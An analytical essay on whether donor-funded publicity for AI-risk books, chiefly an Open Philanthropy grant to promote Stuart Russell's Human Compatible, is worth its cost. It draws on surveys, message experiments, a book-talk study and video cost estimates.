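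As evidence that the money worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many other ways that could explain the gap. A better test would be whether American opinion moved toward the donors' views after they started spending.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, raised a related problem with Sacks's theory. He told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, whereas the billionaires talk about extinction. If donors had shaped the public's fears, the two groups should have more similar worries. But Adelstein is sympathetic to the movement and gave no figures. Publicity could also make people more suspicious of AI in general without changing the reasons they give.

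He also argued that a risk is no less serious because some rich people believe in it. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that the organization supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and saw enormous potential benefits in AI. His point is true, but neither statement answers the complaint that donors can decide which serious problems get a publicist.

The complaint seems weak when applied to *Human Compatible*. A commercial publisher had already published the book, major newspapers had already reviewed it, and any editor Press Shop contacted could say no. The complaint is stronger for journalism fellowships, where donors pay for reporters to work in newsrooms, although the newsrooms presumably still choose what to publish.

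Groups other than Open Philanthropy also pay for publicity. Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, highlighted a *WIRED* report that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the messages of a group called Build American AI. The Press Shop grant would have paid for three videos at that price. Tech Oversight Project objected mainly that viewers were not told who was paying.

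Émile P. Torres, a critic of longtermism, objects to outreach for a different reason, arguing that marketing changes the ideas themselves. In *Selling "longtermism"*, Torres (2022) pointed out that MacAskill publicly favored a mild definition of longtermism because it appealed to more people, even though he thought a stronger version was probably right. MacAskill also left vast numbers of digital people out of *What We Owe the Future*. He said he had run out of space, but Torres suspected he thought the idea would sound too strange. This criticism is hard to apply to Russell, who wrote about machines wiping out humanity in both his book and his newspaper essay.

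### The $10 million book campaign

In *Announcing What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill wrote that he hoped to use the book's launch as a "springboard for wider promotion of longtermism" and to get journalists talking about the idea. The campaign's cost is much less clear than its aims.

In *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (November 2022), Torres put the promotional budget at roughly $10 million, which would be almost 600 times the Press Shop grant. In another article, Torres attributed the figure to an unnamed person with direct knowledge of the campaign. According to this person, MacAskill's team had "floated" $10 million as a ceiling, partly thanks to support from Moskovitz, and had hired several PR firms, one of them for $12,000 a month.

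The $10 million figure was a ceiling someone suggested in a discussion, not a budget or a record of what the campaign spent. At $12,000 a month, a firm costs $72,000 for six months, so it would take about 139 such firms to spend $10 million. Advertising and travel could account for a lot more, and people remembered seeing many advertisements for the book in London. But nobody has published accounts that add up to anything like $10 million.

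People repeated the number anyway. One person who had stated it online as fact later marked it as unconfirmed, because the several people who had mentioned it might all have heard it from Torres. Another said, based on vague impressions, that the campaign had probably cost between $1.5 million and $10 million. Some readers took the lack of a denial from MacAskill's side as evidence for the figure. But the climate researcher John Halstead's silence about the budget is little evidence for it, because his complaint to the magazine, *A letter to the Bulletin of Atomic Scientists*, was mainly about an accusation of research misconduct.

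If the anonymous source was right about the monthly fee, $17,000 would pay for about six weeks of a publicist's time. Press Shop may have charged less in 2020, but the fee suggests that the grant funded a short campaign or part of a longer one.

Open Philanthropy doesn't publish all its spending, so readers can't tell from its published grants what it spent on MacAskill's book. It noted on the page for *The Alignment Problem* that it had paid Christian through a contractor agreement, and that it typically doesn't publish pages for those. If it had hired Press Shop the same way, the $17,000 might never have become public. It may also have made more than the four known book awards.

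Publishing a grant page also doesn't let newspaper readers know who paid for the publicity behind a review or interview, because they have no particular reason to look up the book on the funder's website. It is unknown whether Press Shop told the journalists it contacted that Open Philanthropy was funding its work.

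## What surveys, experiments and cost estimates show about such outreach

There is no known published evaluation of the Press Shop grant, so the evidence on whether it could have worked is indirect. The main sources are a survey of people who went on to work on these problems, experiments with messages about AI risk, and a cost estimate for AI safety videos. Only one source, a study of a Harvard book talk, covers anything close to book publicity.

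### What drew people into the field

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy ran a survey that it cited in its 2021 call for outreach proposals. Advisers who worked in AI safety, biosecurity and related fields suggested whom to invite, and mostly chose people they had come to think highly of since 2017. Open Philanthropy offered each of the 242 people it invited $200 to fill in a form that probably took about three hours, and 217 did so.

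In the survey Eli Rose ran with Claire Zabel, respondents rated how much each of 34 organizations, bodies of writing and discussion groups had helped or hindered them. An item received 10 points for "helped a lot", 3 for "helped" and 1 for "slightly helped". Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that, on this and other measures, writing received 20% to 30% of the credit and organizations 60% to 70%. Rose counted books, articles and blogs together, so there is no separate share for books.

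Writing got less credit when respondents could name anything. Before showing them the list, Rose and Zabel asked respondents for the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do. Only about 38% of the 867 entries Rose counted named a particular person, organization, piece of writing or discussion group. The rest included things like a supportive family. Within that 38%, writing got roughly 15% of the credit and direct contact with particular people got 30%, so writing made up about 6% of all entries, or around 50.

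Russell was not among the top-scoring writers, but the survey was done too early to show much about *Human Compatible*. Rose thought most of the influences it recorded dated from 2015 to 2018, before the book was published. Respondents typically came to the advisers' attention two to four years after first hearing of the ideas.

The answers about first encounters are more informative about publicity. Open Philanthropy found that William MacAskill's podcast interviews had introduced about half as many respondents to effective altruism or related ideas as his book *Doing Good Better* had. The numbers were tiny, but publicists arrange interviews, and some people evidently first encounter these ideas that way. Others started with the blog *Wait But Why*, which had a post on superintelligence based partly on Bostrom's work. A book can therefore influence people who never open it and who later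 credit someone else. A friend or other personal contact played some part in 36% of introductions.

The survey mostly left out people who read a book and did nothing, so its results don't show what share of readers a book influenced. If 20 respondents credited the same book, they would be one reader in 100 if 2,000 people had read it, but one in 10,000 if 200,000 had. The survey also missed anyone the book put off entirely. The first-person essay *How I failed to form views on AI safety* describes a reader in between, who read *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible*, took a course on AI safety, and still couldn't explain well why people thought the subject important.

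Open Philanthropy also warned that people may remember their younger selves as more sympathetic to the ideas than they were. The wording of the questions affected the answers too. In a sample of 50 respondents, about 20% named one influence as a top factor and then ranked a different one above it after seeing the list. Open Philanthropy came first or second when the form offered its name and 13th or 15th when it didn't. Respondents also knew that a major funder would read their answers.

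A later survey would be more likely to reach Russell's readers. In Coefficient Giving's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal writes that her team ran a similar survey in 2023. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, over 60% of the several hundred people Coefficient Giving surveyed said a specific field-building project was one of the most important factors in their choice of path. That supports paying for outreach in general, but courses, conferences and career advice all count as such projects.

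### Headlines, test messages and a book talk

Experiments can include people who would never have picked up a book about AI. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The experiments tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their plans before collecting the data.

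Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, as a source of harm today, or as a benefit. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms, which remained the larger concern. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

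This makes one possible side effect of publicizing Russell's book less likely. But one subject can also crowd out another in the press, which an experiment on individual readers can't detect. For example, an editor with room for one article on AI may run the interview about extinction and drop the story about biased hiring software.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) were more doubtful about extinction messages. They argued that such warnings had failed to produce lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the danger relates to them. They also argued, with support from message tests, that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Because they were advocating a change of message as well as testing it, an independent replication would be valuable.

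A publicist could have pitched *Human Compatible* as a book about social media feeds or about the loss of human control, since it covers both. The feeds would probably have been easier to pitch, but readers drawn by that topic might not have read on to the argument about objectives.

The closest match to book publicity is a March 2026 Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies went largely unimpeded. The audience answered before and after a 13-minute talk by Soares, a 35-minute conversation in which Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and 13 minutes of questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

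| Prior familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| All who completed both surveys | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which was a move of only one step on the seven ranges respondents chose from. Most respondents (61%) gave the same answer both times.

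The study had no control group, and the speaker was a co-author of both the study and the book. People who have just heard an hour of argument may also give the answer they think is expected, even anonymously. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure. They did not report a later follow-up, so it is unclear how long the change lasted.

A publicist may learn more from who was in the audience than from how their views changed. Newcomers changed their views the most, but only 16 of the 89 people had heard little or nothing about the subject beforehand. The audience's starting estimate was also far above the 5% median that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. A book event seems to attract people who are already interested, whereas a newspaper review or general radio program can reach people who aren't.

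These studies are weak evidence about the effect of reading a book. A headline takes seconds to read and the Harvard event took an hour, while a book like Russell's takes most people many hours, usually over days or weeks. Readers also choose to start it and can stop whenever they like. Someone who finishes has read the objections and the proposed solution as well as the warning, so the effect could be larger, longer lasting or different in kind.

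The headline experiments are a better guide to people who see a review but never buy the book. For most books, these people probably outnumber the buyers, and they are the ones a publicist reaches directly. The experiments suggest that they might become somewhat more worried for a while.

### The price of a viewer's time

In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen estimated what AI safety channels on YouTube get for their money. They counted the minutes people spent watching and multiplied them by three weights:

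- Audience: 1 for a random person, and more for someone with unusual influence or talent. Most values should fall between 1 and 10, but an audience consisting only of the US president might get a billion.
- Fidelity: how well the video conveys an important message, compared with the average AI safety video by Robert Miles, one of the first people to make them.
- Alignment: from 1 for the message the funder most wants to spread to −1 for its opposite.

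They divided the result by the channel's cost, which included the market value of unpaid work, minus its own revenue. Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 weighted minutes per dollar. They calculated that a dollar would buy 8 minutes of YouTube advertising, or 10 minutes from someone paid the world's average wage to watch.

That comparison overstates the channels' advantage, because the 8 and 10 minutes are unweighted. Abramovitch put Miles's costs at about $1 million over ten years and his audience's viewing at 31.6 million minutes, which is 32 unweighted minutes per dollar. That is three or four times as many as the alternatives, rather than 15 to 40 times. Multiplying the 32 by 12, the audience weight they gave Miles, produces about 380.

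Abramovitch gave Miles's audience that weight partly because he asked about 50 people and nearly all of them named Miles first. He asked most of them at two gatherings popular with the San Francisco AI community. Three said they worked in AI safety because of the videos, which is evidence of influence, though the people he asked were much more likely than most to be receptive to them.

Michaël Trazzi, who runs the channel The Inside View, objected to both the data and the weights. He said the estimate for his TikTok videos was too low by a factor of ten, and that viewers watched about 12% of his most popular podcasts, whereas Abramovitch and Chen had often assumed 33%. They had given his YouTube channel a combined weight of 0.2, while Trazzi's own figure was 2.7. He has an interest in a high score, but another commenter also thought 0.2 was unreasonable. Abramovitch replied that the weights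 were subjective and invited readers to substitute their own.

Even an undisputed count of minutes watched would not show what viewers did afterward. 80,000 Hours had good data on its own audience, but its video team still estimated the value of an hour of watching only to within a factor of 100, at between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading its website.

### What $17,000 would have to buy

Whether a book campaign is worth the money also depends on how many people it reaches and how much each one matters. The following figures are illustrative, because nobody knows how many extra readers Press Shop found. An extra reader here is someone who read *Human Compatible* only because of the campaign.

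| Extra readers | Cost of each | Total value at $5 a reader | At $20 | At $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $34.00 | $2,500 | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| 2,000 | $8.50 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |

The campaign is worth less than it costs in both cases if each reader is valued at $5, and more if each is valued at $50. The number of readers determines whether it is worth its cost only at values in between.

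Miles's videos offer a rough benchmark of 32 minutes per dollar. If each extra reader spent ten hours on the book, the grant would have produced about 18 minutes of reading per dollar with 500 extra readers and 71 with 2,000. The comparison favors the book, because Miles's costs include making the videos, while the $17,000 grant excludes the cost of writing and publishing *Human Compatible*. Ten hours may also be too high, since many people don't finish the books they buy.

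A funder hoping to recruit researchers would value some readers far more than others. When Open Philanthropy asked advisers to suggest people for its 2020 survey, its rough test was whether they would give up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization to stop the person from being magically barred from the field. By that standard, a $17,000 campaign breaks even if it has an 11% chance of bringing in one such person who would otherwise have stayed out. Each extra reader would need, on average, about a 1 in 4,400 chance of being that person if the campaign added 500 readers, or about 1 in 17,600 if it added 2,000.

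Those odds look easy to beat, which may be why a funder would approve a small publicity grant without much analysis. But a book is rarely the only reason someone chooses a career. If it deserved a tenth of the credit, the odds would have to be one in 440 or one in 1,760. The $150,000 was also a quick guide for choosing whom to survey, and Open Philanthropy expected its advisers to interpret it differently.

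Several records could replace these guesses, if they still exist:

- Press Shop's pitch log, with the date and recipient of each pitch and any reply. Set against the dated coverage of the book, it would show which items the firm might have secured.
- The contract or invoice, which would show when the work took place and who would have paid without the grant.
- Weekly sales in each country and format. Sales usually fall in the months after a launch, and the pandemic disrupted bookselling in spring 2020, so a decline would not mean that the campaign had failed.
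- Sales of similar books from fall 2019 that had no second round of publicity. If Russell's sales fell more slowly than theirs, the difference would be a rough estimate of the extra copies, though some copies go unread and library loans don't appear in sales figures.
- The answers to the 2023 survey. Coefficient Giving could search them for *Human Compatible* and ask anyone who mentioned the book where they had first heard of it.
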